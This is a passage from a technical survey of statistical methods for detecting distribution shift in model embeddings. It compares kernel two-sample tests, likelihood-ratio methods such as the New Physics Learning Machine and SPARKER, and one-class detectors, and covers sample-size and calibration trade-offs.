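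Classifier tests are closely related to this method. If f is a classifier's score and the kernel is f(x)f(y), MMD is the difference between the two samples' average scores. If the kernel uses only the sign of f, MMD measures how far the classifier's accuracy is from 50%. Liu and colleagues point out that using only the sign discards the classifier's confidence, so a borderline input counts as much as an obvious one and the statistic becomes noisier. A classifier test also fixes f during training, whereas a deep-kernel test learns only a similarity measure in training and uses the test data to find the function that best separates the two samples.

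Liu and colleagues prove that their training method finds the best kernel in the family as the sample grows, if there is a single best one and the optimisation succeeds. Their theory also suggests that when N inputs are split between training and testing, the training part should grow like (N√log N)^(3/4). If N grows 100-fold, from 1,000 to 100,000, the training part should grow about 38-fold.

Data used to learn a kernel can't be reused for the test, and even a good kernel may not make up for that loss. With 1,000 images per collection for training and 1,031 for testing, the deep kernel detected the difference between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 in 74.4% of runs. MMD-FUSE, which doesn't need to split the data, detected it in 93.7% of runs in a separate experiment.

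### The likelihood ratio

The Neyman–Pearson lemma sets a limit on the power of any test. Suppose we know both p_ref and p_test exactly. Among all tests with a given false-positive rate, the most powerful one rejects when the likelihood ratio of the batch is above a threshold. For independent inputs, the logarithm of this ratio is a sum:

Σ_i log [p_test(z_i) / p_ref(z_i)]

In the dense-cluster example, where 5% of the test sample follows N(0, 0.1²) instead of N(0, 1), an embedding at 0 adds 0.37 to the sum, while one farther than about 0.35 from 0 subtracts about 0.05. For 1,000 normal inputs, the sum averages about −6, with a standard deviation of 3.4. With the anomalies, it averages about 7, so the test has a power of about 98%, compared with about 95% for counting the values between −0.2 and 0.2.

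A developer looking for unknown anomalies doesn't know p_test, and the lemma no longer identifies a best test. Amram and colleagues explain that when the size or location of a signal can vary, there may be no single test that is most powerful in every case. The developer can still estimate the ratio from the data and use the estimate in the same formula.

### Learning the ratio from two samples

The likelihood-ratio approach writes the test distribution as a distortion of the reference distribution,

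p_test(z) = p_ref(z) exp(f(z))

and trains a model for f. Where f is 0.7, test inputs are about twice as common as under normal conditions, and where f is 0 nothing has changed.

The loss function for training f follows from the likelihood. Let N be the number of test inputs expected under normal conditions, so that n_ref(z) = N p_ref(z) is the expected number per unit of volume. If the number of inputs can vary as a Poisson count, the log-likelihood of a batch under a density n is Σ log n(z_i) − ∫ n(z) dz. Subtracting its value for n_ref from its value for n_ref exp(f) gives

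Σ_test f(z) − ∫ n_ref(z) (exp(f(z)) − 1) dz

We can't compute the integral exactly, but the reference sample estimates it. If that sample has m inputs, each stands for w = N/m expected test inputs. Changing the sign turns the expression into a loss to minimise:

L(f) = Σ_ref w (exp(f(z)) − 1) − Σ_test f(z)

The test statistic is t = −2L, twice the log-likelihood ratio at the best f.

The loss has a simple solution if f is constant within a region. Suppose the region contains 1,590 of 10,000 reference inputs and 198 of 1,000 test inputs. With w = 0.1, its part of the loss is

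159 (exp(f) − 1) − 198 f

The derivative, 159 exp(f) − 198, is zero when exp(f) = 198/159 = 1.25, which is the observed count divided by the expected count. Taking the logarithm gives f = 0.22.

The same calculation works at every point if the samples are large and f can take any shape. Grosso and colleagues write the loss as an integral of n_ref (exp(f) − 1) − n_test f. Its derivative with respect to f at a point is n_ref exp(f) − n_test, which is zero when

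f = log(n_test / n_ref)

The second derivative, n_ref exp(f), is positive, so this is the only minimum. If the expected and actual numbers of inputs are equal, the minimizing f is the log density ratio, log(p_test/p_ref). If they differ, the test can also detect an unusual number of inputs.

An ordinary classifier can estimate the same ratio. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) notes that the likelihood ratio equals the classifier's odds multiplied by a known constant. With 10,000 reference inputs and 1,000 test inputs, the constant is 10. If the classifier gives an embedding a 20% probability of coming from the test sample, the odds are 0.25 and the likelihood ratio is 2.5.

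### Why the choice of coordinates cancels

A density ratio, unlike a density, doesn't depend on the coordinates. If y = g(z) is an invertible, differentiable change of coordinates with Jacobian matrix J_g(z), both densities are divided by the same factor:

p_test,Y(y) / p_ref,Y(y) = [p_test(z) / |det J_g(z)|] / [p_ref(z) / |det J_g(z)|] = p_test(z) / p_ref(z)

In the earlier example, z lies between 0 and 1 and has reference density 2z. If the test density is 1 everywhere, the densities at z = 0.1 under the same three encoders are:

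| What the encoder returns | Reference density | Test density | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| z² | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| z⁴ | 50 | 250 | 5 |

A test based on the exact ratio would treat this point the same way under all three.

An estimate of the ratio can still depend on the coordinates. For example, a model made of Gaussian kernels can easily represent a round cluster but needs several kernels for one that the encoder has stretched into a thin curve.

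### The New Physics Learning Machine

*Learning New Physics from a Machine* (2018) introduced a likelihood-ratio test of this kind for particle physics, using a neural network for f. The method became known as the New Physics Learning Machine. *Learning new physics efficiently with nonparametric methods* (2022) replaces the network with other kinds of model. Bright-Thonney and colleagues apply a version made of Gaussian kernels to embeddings:

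1. Take a test sample and a much larger reference sample, and weight the reference inputs by w.
2. Build f as a weighted sum of Gaussian kernels. The number of kernels is about the square root of the total number of inputs, so 1,000 test inputs and 10,000 reference inputs need about 105.
3. Train the weights to distinguish the two samples, with a penalty that keeps f smooth. The training uses the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, which also leads to the log density ratio.
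4. Compute t = −2L on the same inputs.
5. Repeat the training and the calculation on many anomaly-free batches. The p-value is the share of these batches with a larger t.

The method needs no held-out data, because every calibration batch goes through the same training as the test batch. Overfitting raises t for normal batches too, and the calibration measures by how much. The method can therefore use every test input both to train f and to compute t, which matters when only a few of them are anomalous.

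A large reference sample also helps with rare anomalies. Using 10,000 reference inputs instead of 1,000 cuts the variance due to reference sampling to a tenth.

The kernel width has the same effect as the bandwidth in MMD. Bright-Thonney and colleagues run the test with six widths and average the p-values. Five of the widths are between the 1st and 99th percentiles of pairwise distances, and the sixth is twice the 99th percentile. They accept that averaging is usually less powerful than using the best single width, which a developer can't know beforehand.

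### How overfitting costs power

Calibration keeps the false-positive rate correct, but it can't restore the power lost to overfitting. A more flexible model finds larger chance differences between normal samples, which raises the threshold for detecting a real anomaly.

In some versions of the New Physics Learning Machine with suitable penalties, t for normal batches approximately follows a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of trainable parameters. The table applies this approximation to a deviation that raises t by 15 on average, roughly as much as the dense cluster of 50 anomalies would. The calculation assumes that all three models can represent the deviation.

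| Trainable parameters | Threshold for t at a 5% false-positive rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 97% |
| 10 | 18.3 | 76% |
| 100 | 124 | 27% |

The evidence is more mixed than this calculation suggests. *Learning New Physics from a Machine* found that sensitivity did not depend much on the size of its neural network. A penalty can make a large network behave like a smaller one, so the network may be less flexible than its number of parameters implies. Adding an uninformative input variable did reduce sensitivity in the same experiments. The paper tentatively attributes this loss to overfitting and a poor choice of network.

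Amram and colleagues warn that stronger penalties lower t on normal data but can also stop the model from representing a sharp, local excess. Rare anomalies in the bulk may produce such an excess.

### SPARKER

Grosso and colleagues designed SPARKER for anomalies that are rare and hard to separate from normal data. It uses very few Gaussian kernels, five by default, but lets them move. Each kernel i has a position and an amplitude a_i, and its value k_i(z) falls from 1 towards 0 with distance. The model is

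f(z) = Σ_i a_i k_i(z)² / Σ_j k_j(z)

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Place the kernels on randomly chosen inputs, with all amplitudes at zero, so that the model starts with a density ratio of 1 everywhere.
2. Start with a width of twice the 99th percentile of pairwise distances. Reduce it steadily to half the 1st percentile while training the positions and amplitudes to minimise L.
3. Save the model at several widths and compute t for each.
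4. Convert each t to a p-value by comparing it with t at the same width in anomaly-free runs. Combine the p-values into one statistic, the average of the largest −log p and the mean −log p.
5. Compare the combined statistic with its values in the anomaly-free runs to get the final p-value.

Using few kernels keeps the threshold low because the model has few ways to fit chance clusters. But the number of kernels also limits how many separate regions the model can pick out, so five are enough only if the anomalies occupy a few regions.

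The kernels are local, so f is close to zero wherever no kernel is nearby. Zero is the correct value where nothing has changed, so the model needs no kernels there. During training, test inputs attract a kernel with a positive amplitude and reference inputs repel it. In unchanged regions the two forces nearly cancel, but an excess of test inputs pulls the kernel toward it.

The denominator in the formula makes the kernels compete. Suppose two kernels have values 0.8 and 0.2 at some point. In an ordinary sum with equal amplitudes, the first would contribute four times as much as the second, but here it contributes sixteen times as much. As a result, nearby kernels of the same sign tend to push each other away. In an experiment with anomalous points at −5 and −10, two kernels both moved to −10 without competition, but moved to different points with it. Competition also makes the kernels less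 likely to all settle on the same chance cluster and miss a real anomaly.

Shrinking the kernel width σ during training lets the kernels first move towards distant anomalies and then respond to a smaller region around them. The pull of an input on a kernel at distance d contains the factor exp(−d²/2σ²). For an anomaly 10 units away, this factor is 0.61 at σ = 10 but only about 2 × 10⁻²² at σ = 1, so a narrow kernel would hardly move towards it.

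A wide kernel mixes the anomalies with too many normal inputs. Grosso and colleagues estimate the strength of an anomaly at a given width as the number of anomalous inputs within the kernel's range divided by the square root of the total number of inputs in that range. If the range contains 60 anomalies among 10,000 inputs, the strength is 0.6 standard deviations. If a narrower range contains the same 60 anomalies among 900 inputs, the strength is 2. This estimate is a rule of thumb and doesn't prove that the kernels will find the anomaly.

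SPARKER also minimises L directly instead of using cross-entropy, so training optimises the quantity the test uses. Grosso and colleagues report that this gave higher power in their experiments with rare anomalies.

### Dependence on the model

SPARKER's few local kernels suit it to small clusters, but Grosso and colleagues acknowledge that these kernels are not ideal for a change in the overall scale of the data. If a new camera slightly alters every photograph, the change may spread across the whole embedding, and a classifier or the energy distance may describe it more simply.

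Trying several settings makes the test depend less on any one of them, but the calibration must repeat the whole search, as it must with several bandwidths. Amram and colleagues note that trying too many combinations can reduce power. A developer can safely tune the settings on separate normal data, but not by searching for settings that make the current batch significant.

### The cost of retraining

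A classifier or deep-kernel test trains one model for each batch, and shuffling the held-out data takes little time because that model stays fixed. The New Physics Learning Machine and SPARKER, however, must train a new model for every calibration batch. At 20 seconds per training run, the 300 runs that Grosso and colleagues used in their experiments would take 100 minutes.

A developer can reuse the calibration for later batches as long as the encoder, batch size, reference sample and normal conditions stay the same, so most of the delay comes at the start.

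Very small p-values take many more runs to estimate. Particle physicists usually require five standard deviations to claim a discovery, which corresponds to a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Estimating a p-value that small by counting would take more than three million runs, or about two years at 20 seconds each. Bright-Thonney and colleagues instead fit a chi-squared curve to fewer runs and extrapolate. Amram and colleagues caution that experiments support this curve for the New Physics Learning Machine, but no theorem does. For a monitor that works at a 5% or 1% false-positive rate, a few hundred or a few thousand runs are enough.

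Calibration also requires a lot of normal data. A developer with little data might draw the calibration batches from the reference sample used in training. Those batches would resemble the reference sample more closely than new normal data does, so the threshold would be too low. For a simple test that looks for an excess in one region, the false-positive rate would be about 12% instead of 5% if the reference and test samples were the same size, and about 6% if the reference sample were ten times as large as the test sample. Drawing the calibration batches from separate normal data avoids the problem.

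## Choosing the embedding and the sample size

A developer should choose the embedding and the sample size together. A small batch can reveal anomalies if the encoder maps them to a region with few normal inputs, but even a large batch may not if the encoder scatters them among the normal inputs.

### How many inputs a rare anomaly needs

Suppose a region of the embedding contains a share p of normal inputs and a share s of anomalies. In a normal batch of n inputs, the region contains np inputs on average, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). If a fraction λ of the batch is anomalous, the average becomes

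n[(1 − λ)p + λs] = np + nλ(s − p)

Measured in standard deviations, the excess is

λ√n (s − p) / √(p(1 − p))

In the dense-cluster example, the interval from −0.2 to 0.2 has p = 0.159 and s = 0.954. With λ = 5% and n = 1,000, the formula gives the excess of 3.4 standard deviations found earlier. If λ falls to a fifth of its value, √n must grow fivefold to keep the same excess, so n must grow 25-fold.

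| Anomaly fraction λ | Inputs needed for the same excess | Anomalies among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 250 | 25 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 |
| 1% | 25,000 | 250 |
| 0.1% | 2,500,000 | 2,500 |

The formula assumes that the developer knows p exactly. If the developer estimates p from a reference sample of m inputs, nm/(n + m) replaces n in the formula. This number is always below m, so a small reference sample limits the test no matter how much new data the developer collects. To match the 25,000 inputs in the table, a developer with 100,000 reference inputs needs a batch of about 33,000, while no batch is large enough for a developer with only 25,000 reference inputs.

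The rule overestimates the required batch size when anomalies fall in a region that is normally almost empty. If only one normal input in 100,000 falls there, five anomalies are convincing evidence of a shift, and a batch of 500 contains five on average when λ is 1%. The required batch size then grows only as 1/λ. A one-class detector can also flag these anomalies individually.

The rule is too optimistic if normal batches differ from one another by more than chance. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial changes into a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. In their weaker scenarios, they changed a yes-or-no label in up to about 1.4% of a batch's rows. Neither of their two best tests detected this reliably, although each batch had about 2.75 million rows and the reference sample had 100,000. If the rows were independent,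 the number of "yes" labels would have been more than four standard deviations above what was expected. The tests may have been insensitive to a change in one column, but natural variation between batches probably contributed too, since one unaltered batch had a test statistic about 20 times the normal average.

### What each method needs from an embedding

The encoder affects the formula only through p and s. In the earlier example with dogs, the region for cats contains a third of normal inputs and all the dogs, so (s − p)/√(p(1 − p)) is 1.4. If a better encoder put all the dogs in a region with only 1% of normal inputs, the factor would rise to 9.9, and the test would need a batch about one-fiftieth the size.

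The one-class detector benefits even more, because it can now flag the dogs without flagging every cat. It could catch all the dogs at a false-positive rate of 1% if its score distinguishes the new region. So an embedding that is good for the detector usually helps the test too.

### Classifier features

One-class detectors commonly use the vector just before a classifier's final layer. Which score suits this vector depends on how training has arranged the classes. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) used six collections of outside images to compare 22 scores on two kinds of image classifier, a convolutional network trained from scratch and a vision transformer that started from pretrained weights.

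In the convolutional networks, the embeddings of each class had shrunk towards a single point, and these points lined up with the weights of the final layer, a pattern called neural collapse. Scores computed from the final layer's outputs, such as the largest output, were best at detecting images similar in content to the training data. For less similar images, the best scores mostly used an embedding's position relative to the classes and the boundaries between them.

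The transformers had collapsed much less, and scores based on reconstruction did well. Such a score measures how much of a new embedding is lost when it is rebuilt from only the directions in which normal embeddings vary most. If normal embeddings lie close to a plane, for example, the score is the distance from that plane, so an embedding can have a high score even if its position along the plane is ordinary.

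Removing the minor directions before scoring can also help. In the convolutional networks, this improved the Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons, but not enough to make it one of the best scores.

A developer without examples of anomalies can't tell directly which score will work. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier therefore trained a model that uses eight measurements of collapse to shortlist scores. On a different convolutional network, the best score on the shortlist came much closer to the best of all 22 scores than any fixed choice did, reducing the gap by 55% to 80%. But the developer would still have to pick one score from a shortlist of about eight. Random shortlists of the same size achieved more than half of that reduction. On fine-tuned transformers and a set of ImageNet models, random shortlists did about as well as those the trained model chose.

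### Output probabilities

A classifier's output probabilities are a much smaller embedding, with one number per class. They suit two-sample tests for label shift. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of beach photographs and 90% of other photographs correctly. If beaches make up 10% of the photographs, it labels 18% as beaches. If they rise to 30%, it labels 34% as beaches. Rabanser and colleagues cite a result that any change in class proportions changes the outputs, provided the matrix of the classifier's error rates is invertible. The result doesn't cover new classes or altered images, so they tested other shifts as well.

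*Failing Loudly*, by Rabanser and colleagues, is the standard early comparison of embeddings for shift detection. It tested several ways of reducing an image to a few numbers, each combined with either the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test on each coordinate or MMD, on two collections of small images, *MNIST* (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The shifts included noise, rotations, adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier, and the removal of images from one class. Most shifts affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the eligible images, and test samples ranged from 10 to 10,000 images. The table shows the share of shifts detected at a 5% false-positive rate.

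| Embedding and test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities, KS | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, KS | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained network with 32 outputs, KS | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Untrained network with 32 outputs, MMD | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Class probabilities, MMD | 35% | 50% | not run |
| Classifier two-sample test | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Class probabilities were best with the KS test but among the worst with MMD. MMD's bandwidth may explain the difference. A confident classifier gives most images a probability near 1 for one class, so images from different classes are about √2 apart. The median rule then sets a bandwidth too large for MMD to detect small changes in confidence.

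The averages also combine very different detection rates for different shifts. With class probabilities and 1,000 images, the KS test detected 97% of strong rotations and similar changes, 40% of shifts that removed images from one class, and 10% of weak noise. Some removals were very small. For example, removing 10% of one digit's images lowers its share of the sample from 10% to 9.1%, a drop of less than one standard deviation in a batch of 1,000.

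### The 2026 reproduction

Pullu and colleagues repeated part of this experiment with the KS test on raw pixels and on 32 random combinations of pixels, and with MMD on raw pixels. Their detection rates differed from the originals by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. They didn't repeat the tests on class probabilities, so the reproduction supports the original measurements in general but not the finding that class probabilities work best.

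With 1,000 images, MMD detected 60% of class removals on the digits and 27% on CIFAR-10, while the KS tests detected at most 27% and 13%, respectively. Adversarial changes were the hardest to detect. On CIFAR-10, MMD detected 7% of them and the KS tests detected none.

For the KS test on raw pixels, the next table shows the smallest test sample at which the median p-value fell below 0.05.

| Shift | 10% affected | 50% affected | 100% affected |
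|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 10,000 | 200 | 50 |
| Rotation, translation and zoom | more than 10,000 | 500 | 200 |
| Class removal | more than 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Adversarial change | not detected | not detected | not detected |

The noise results fit the 1/λ² rule well. Halving the affected share from 100% to 50% quadrupled the required sample size, from 50 to 200. At 10%, the rule predicts 5,000, but Pullu and colleagues tested no sample sizes between 1,000 and 10,000.

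The results for combined changes to images and class proportions don't show that a small sample can reveal rare anomalies. The median p-value fell below 0.05 with only 50 images even in the 10% setting, but that percentage describes only one part of the change. In the original design, one combination also altered half the images in every setting, and the other kept images from only one class.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may work better when a shift affects 10% of the images. That is good advice if the affected images are individually unusual, as very noisy ones are. It doesn't help with class removal, since all the remaining images are normal.

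### Sample size in a medical study

*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) studied larger images and shifts in which every input is ordinary. It used 130,486 retinal photographs and a model that grades diabetic eye disease. The model caught between 50% and 79% of the cases that needed referral, depending on the patients' ethnicity, so a change in the mix of patients could affect its overall accuracy even if no photograph was unusual.

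The researchers simulated such changes by drawing test samples from one subgroup of patients or photographs. The table shows how often a classifier two-sample test detected the change after training on 1,000 photographs from each distribution.

| Subgroup defined by | 10 test photographs | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of other illnesses | 36% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Image quality | 14% | 47% | 81% | 100% |
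| Patient's sex | 6% | 4% | 8% | 4% |

Larger test samples didn't help detect shifts in patients' sex, because the classifier hadn't learned to recognise it. With 30,000 training photographs, however, the test detected 79% of these shifts using 500 test photographs. For shifts in image quality, with 100 test photographs, replacing the 50-layer network with one that had four convolutional layers lowered the detection rate from 81% to 6%.

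Koch and colleagues also ran KS tests on the outputs of the existing grading model, which needed no further training. These tests matched the classifier test at detecting other illnesses, even with 100 photographs, but missed changes in patients' sex. Training a model to grade eye disease does little to make it retain information about sex. Monitoring the model's outputs is an easy first check, but a developer who worries about a particular subgroup should confirm that the embedding responds to it.

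The subgroup's normal share also matters. About 69% of the training photographs came from Latin American patients and 6% from Asian patients. If a test could recognise each group perfectly, λ = s = 1 in the formula, and the excess would be √(n(1 − p)/p). A change to only Latin American patients would then need about 35 times as many photographs as a change to only Asian patients. In the experiment, the Latin American shift was indeed the hardest ethnicity shift to detect, and only the classifier test detected it.

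### Contrastive and general-purpose encoders

Contrastive training pulls the embeddings of matching inputs together and pushes others apart. Without class labels, the matching inputs are usually altered copies of the same input. The encoder learns to ignore the alterations, as Das and Chaudhari's did with blur, so a developer should leave out any alteration that resembles a fault the detector needs to catch.

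When labels are available, inputs of the same class count as matching. Bright-Thonney and colleagues trained encoders this way, with a smaller classification loss added, and used only four dimensions. The Mahalanobis distance works better when classes are compact and well separated, and a likelihood-ratio test works better in few dimensions. For photographs, they kept a pretrained network fixed and trained only a small network on top of it, which took about an hour on one graphics processor.

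This approach depends on how accurate the labels are. In an appendix, Bright-Thonney and colleagues randomly mislabelled 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of their simulated particle-collision training data. With the anomaly fraction fixed, the significance of the New Physics Learning Machine's result fell from 4 standard deviations with correct labels to about 2 with 10% mislabelled. Since the excess in a given region grows with √n, making up for that loss would take roughly four times as many inputs.

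General-purpose encoders need no training on the developer's own data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used CLIP, which relates images to text, to measure how far each collection of outside images was from the training data. Three versions of CLIP ranked the collections in nearly the same order under three of the four distances tested. This suggests that general-purpose embeddings can compare whole datasets consistently when the differences are large. But the researchers warn that CLIP may not represent fine details well, such as the differences between aircraft variants or a scratch on a familiar industrial part. A specialised encoder may help both the detector and the test find such anomalies.

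### The number of dimensions

Extra dimensions can hide a change because they add noise to the distances between embeddings. Suppose two samples of n embeddings have d independent Gaussian coordinates with standard deviation 1, and one coordinate's mean differs by δ. The squared distance between the sample means rises by δ² on average, while its standard deviation from chance alone is √(8d)/n. The shift is therefore

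nδ² / √(8d)

standard deviations. With n = 200 and δ = 0.5, it falls from 8.8 for 4 dimensions to 3.1 for 32 and 1.1 for 256. Keeping the shift constant requires n to grow like √d, so going from 4 to 256 dimensions takes eight times as many inputs. MMD with a wide kernel behaves similarly, because it mainly compares means.

*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) shows that the power of such tests falls polynomially with dimension if the comparison is fair, which in the example means that δ stays fixed as d grows. If every added coordinate also shifted by δ, the total difference would increase and the test could become more powerful. The paper attributes the belief that these tests cope well with many dimensions partly to a confusion between estimation and testing. An estimate of MMD can have a small error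 and still be too noisy to distinguish a small MMD from zero.

Faster versions of MMD can need still more data. The linear-time version uses each embedding in only one comparison. In *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing*, Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2014) found that this version's power to detect a shift in the mean approaches 1 if the signal-to-noise ratio stays constant and the number of samples grows faster than the dimension.

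In practice, a larger embedding may also separate the anomalies better. Bright-Thonney and colleagues trained encoders with up to 32 dimensions instead of 4 on three datasets. The New Physics Learning Machine lost a little sensitivity on CIFAR-10 and particle collisions but gained a little on gravitational-wave data. MMD changed little, while the Mahalanobis distance almost always improved. The researchers suggest that the classes had more room to form compact, separate clusters, which would help only if the anomalies lie outside those clusters.

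The results support trying 32 dimensions, but they don't show what happens with thousands. Bright-Thonney and colleagues expect the New Physics Learning Machine to become much less sensitive with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. They also chose the best kernel width for each result, which a developer looking for unknown anomalies couldn't do.

Tests based on distances can still detect large shifts in ordinary embeddings. *Discovering Distribution Shifts using Latent Space Representations* (Betthauser, Chajewska and colleagues, 2022) applied the energy distance to embeddings of images, text and molecules with 300 to 1,024 dimensions. It repeatedly compared subsamples of 1,000 and detected shifts that reduced the models' accuracy. But it computed p-values from many distances between subsamples of the same data. Those distances aren't independent, so the p-values don't guarantee a false-positive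 rate.

An embedding with many coordinates can have less noise in its distances than the number of coordinates suggests, because coordinates that barely vary add little. A developer can drop those coordinates or keep only the main principal components, but this may remove the direction that reveals the anomalies, as it can with one-class detectors.

### The cost of not knowing where to look

As the dense-cluster example showed, a test loses power when it searches many regions. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. Amram and colleagues distinguish the local p-value, the chance of so large an excess at one particular place, from the global p-value, the chance of one anywhere in the search. The table uses the Bonferroni correction to show how much harder the search makes it to detect a shift, at an overall false-positive rate of 5% and a power of 80%.

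| Regions searched | Threshold in standard deviations | Inputs needed, relative to one known region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 6.2 |

The required sample size rises slowly if the developer can list the candidate regions and one of them fits the anomalies well. Most real anomalies won't match a region on a short list, and the list grows quickly with the embedding's dimension. Dividing each of six coordinates into ten intervals gives a million regions.

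A test that tries to cover every possible difference pays much more. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved a limit on how widely a test can spread its power. Consider M different ways in which the test distribution could depart from the reference distribution, such that evidence for one gives no evidence for the others. Let K be the size of the departure relative to the sampling noise. For any test with false-positive rate α,

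Σ_i (power_i − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)(exp(K²) − 1)

where power_i is the test's power against the i-th departure. If α = 0.05 and K = 2, the best one-sided test for a single known departure has a power of 64%. The right-hand side is 2.55, so a test that treats 100 possible departures equally can exceed its false-positive rate by at most √(2.55/100) = 0.16 for each. Its power is then at most 21%. With 1,000 possible departures, it is at most 10%.

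Janssen's theorem concerns a known reference distribution, but its limit also applies to two-sample tests, because anyone who knew the distribution could draw a reference sample from it and run the two-sample test.

Large samples still help despite the theorem, because K grows with √n for a fixed departure and the limit soon stops mattering. But at any given sample size, some departures are too small for the test to detect in most directions, even though a test designed for one such departure would have a good chance of detecting it. Janssen (2003), in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, also studied tests that maximise the worst-case power over d directions. The smallest departure they can detect grows like d^(1/4), so the sample size needed to detect a fixed departure grows like √d, as in the example with sample means.

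Janssen recommends finding out which departures a test detects best and matching them to those likely in practice. A developer can do this by adding a held-out class to normal batches, changing the class proportions or altering images, and measuring the power of each combination of embedding and test. The results apply only to anomalies similar to the simulated ones, but they can show that a combination misses a fault the developer already expects.

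### Waiting for a batch

Large batches delay detection. If a service receives 1,000 inputs an hour, then under the 1/λ² rule an anomaly that takes an hour to detect at λ = 5% takes 25 hours at 1% and more than three months at 0.1%.

A large batch can also dilute a short burst. If a batch of n inputs contains b anomalies, λ is b/n, and the excess in a region is

b(s − p) / √(np(1 − p))

so it falls as the batch grows. For 60 anomalies from the dense cluster, the excess is 4.1 standard deviations in a batch of 1,000 but only 0.8 in a batch of 25,000. If the burst falls evenly across two batches of 1,000, each has an excess of only 2.1.

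The best window is about as long as the burst, because a shorter one leaves out some of the anomalies and a longer one adds normal inputs. Developers rarely know the length in advance, so it makes sense to run several window sizes at once. Overlapping the windows reduces the risk of splitting a burst. Both measures add tests, so the calibration must cover the whole procedure, as it must with several bandwidths.

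Published detection delays may leave out the time needed to fill a window. Pullu and colleagues compared the 5,000 inputs before each point in a data stream with the 5,000 after it, and report that MMD typically located changes within one or two steps. A live monitor could not run the same comparison until those later inputs arrived.

A control chart can avoid a fixed batch size. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends such charts for monitoring medical AI, because a well-designed chart limits the rate of false alarms while keeping the delay short. One type, the cumulative sum, updates a running total after every input:

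S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + u_t − k)

For a region that normally contains 16% of inputs, u_t could be 1 when an input falls in the region and 0 otherwise, with k = 0.2. The total tends to stay near zero under normal conditions but climbs if the region's share rises above 20%. A large increase triggers the alarm quickly and a small one more slowly, and the developer doesn't need to choose a window. But the developer must still choose the region or another score beforehand, and may miss a change that keeps the region's share below 20%.

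## Measured comparisons of the two approaches on the same data

To compare one-class detectors with two-sample tests, researchers must use both to judge whole batches. They usually average the detector's scores over each batch and calibrate that average on normal batches. In these comparisons, two-sample tests are better at detecting anomalies in dense regions of the data, while averaged one-class scores sometimes do better when the anomalies lie in sparse regions.

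### Held-out classes in scientific data

For each of several datasets, Bright-Thonney and colleagues held out one class as the anomaly and trained an encoder on the known classes. They then mixed a small share of anomalies into test samples.

| Data | Anomaly | Reference sample | Test sample | Share of anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated particle collisions | Higgs boson decays | 50,000 | 10,000 | 0.1–2% |
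| Gravitational-wave recordings | Bursts of white noise | 20,000 | 4,000 | 0.5–10% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | One class of object | 9,000 | 1,800 | 1–10% |
| Microscope images of tissue | Fatty liver disease in mice | 6,296 | 500 | 2.5–20% |
| Photographs of butterflies | Hybrids of known subspecies | 1,764 | 100 | 5–20% |

The two-sample test was the New Physics Learning Machine, a likelihood-ratio test that uses Gaussian kernels. The one-class score was the Mahalanobis distance to the closest class, summed over the test sample. For each share of anomalies, the researchers drew 500 test samples and compared them with 500 anomaly-free samples.

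The learned test was clearly more sensitive than the Mahalanobis sum on the first four datasets. In some of them, it found deviations of about three standard deviations with as few as 1% anomalies. The bursts of white noise form a dense patch close to a normal class, so a distance score has difficulty detecting them. The Mahalanobis sum did well on a sixth, artificial dataset made of Gaussian clusters, which match its assumptions.

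Bright-Thonney and colleagues also trained a classifier on labelled examples of the anomaly to estimate the best possible result from the same embedding. The learned test came close to that benchmark on particle collisions and gravitational waves without using any labelled anomalies.

The largest reported significances need some caution. With 500 anomaly-free samples, significances above about 2.9 standard deviations can't be measured by counting, so they come from a fitted chi-squared curve. The main plots also highlight the best of six kernel widths for each dataset, though they show the average over all six too.

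### A one-class support vector machine at two thresholds

For the tissue images, Bright-Thonney and colleagues also fitted a one-class support vector machine to the same four-dimensional embeddings. It flagged individual tiles, and the share flagged served as the batch statistic. With the threshold set for a 10% false-positive rate, this test performed about as well as the New Physics Learning Machine, but at 1% it had no discriminative power.

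A stricter threshold can have this effect when anomalies lie around the edge of the normal data. Suppose a loose threshold flags 10% of healthy tiles and 50% of diseased ones, while a stricter threshold flags 1% of healthy tiles and only 3% of diseased ones. In a batch of 500 tiles with 10% diseased, the number of tiles flagged by the loose threshold is 3 standard deviations above the number expected in a healthy batch. With the stricter threshold, the difference is less than half a standard deviation. The detector's usefulness for the batch therefore depends on a threshold that the developer has to choose without any examples of anomalies.

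An earlier study had used the same kind of detector successfully on these images, with embeddings of 320 numbers that placed diseased tissue outside the healthy cluster. Bright-Thonney and colleagues point out that an arbitrary embedding doesn't guarantee this separation. The support vector machine failed even more clearly on the gravitational-wave data, where the anomalies overlap strongly with a normal class.

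### Where simpler methods won

On the butterfly data, the Mahalanobis sum was the most sensitive method apart from those given labelled anomalies. The encoder separated the hybrids from the known subspecies more clearly than it separated the anomalies in any other dataset. The learned test also had little data to estimate a density ratio from, since the test sample contained only 100 butterflies. MMD did worst, which Bright-Thonney and colleagues tentatively attribute to a poor choice of kernel width.

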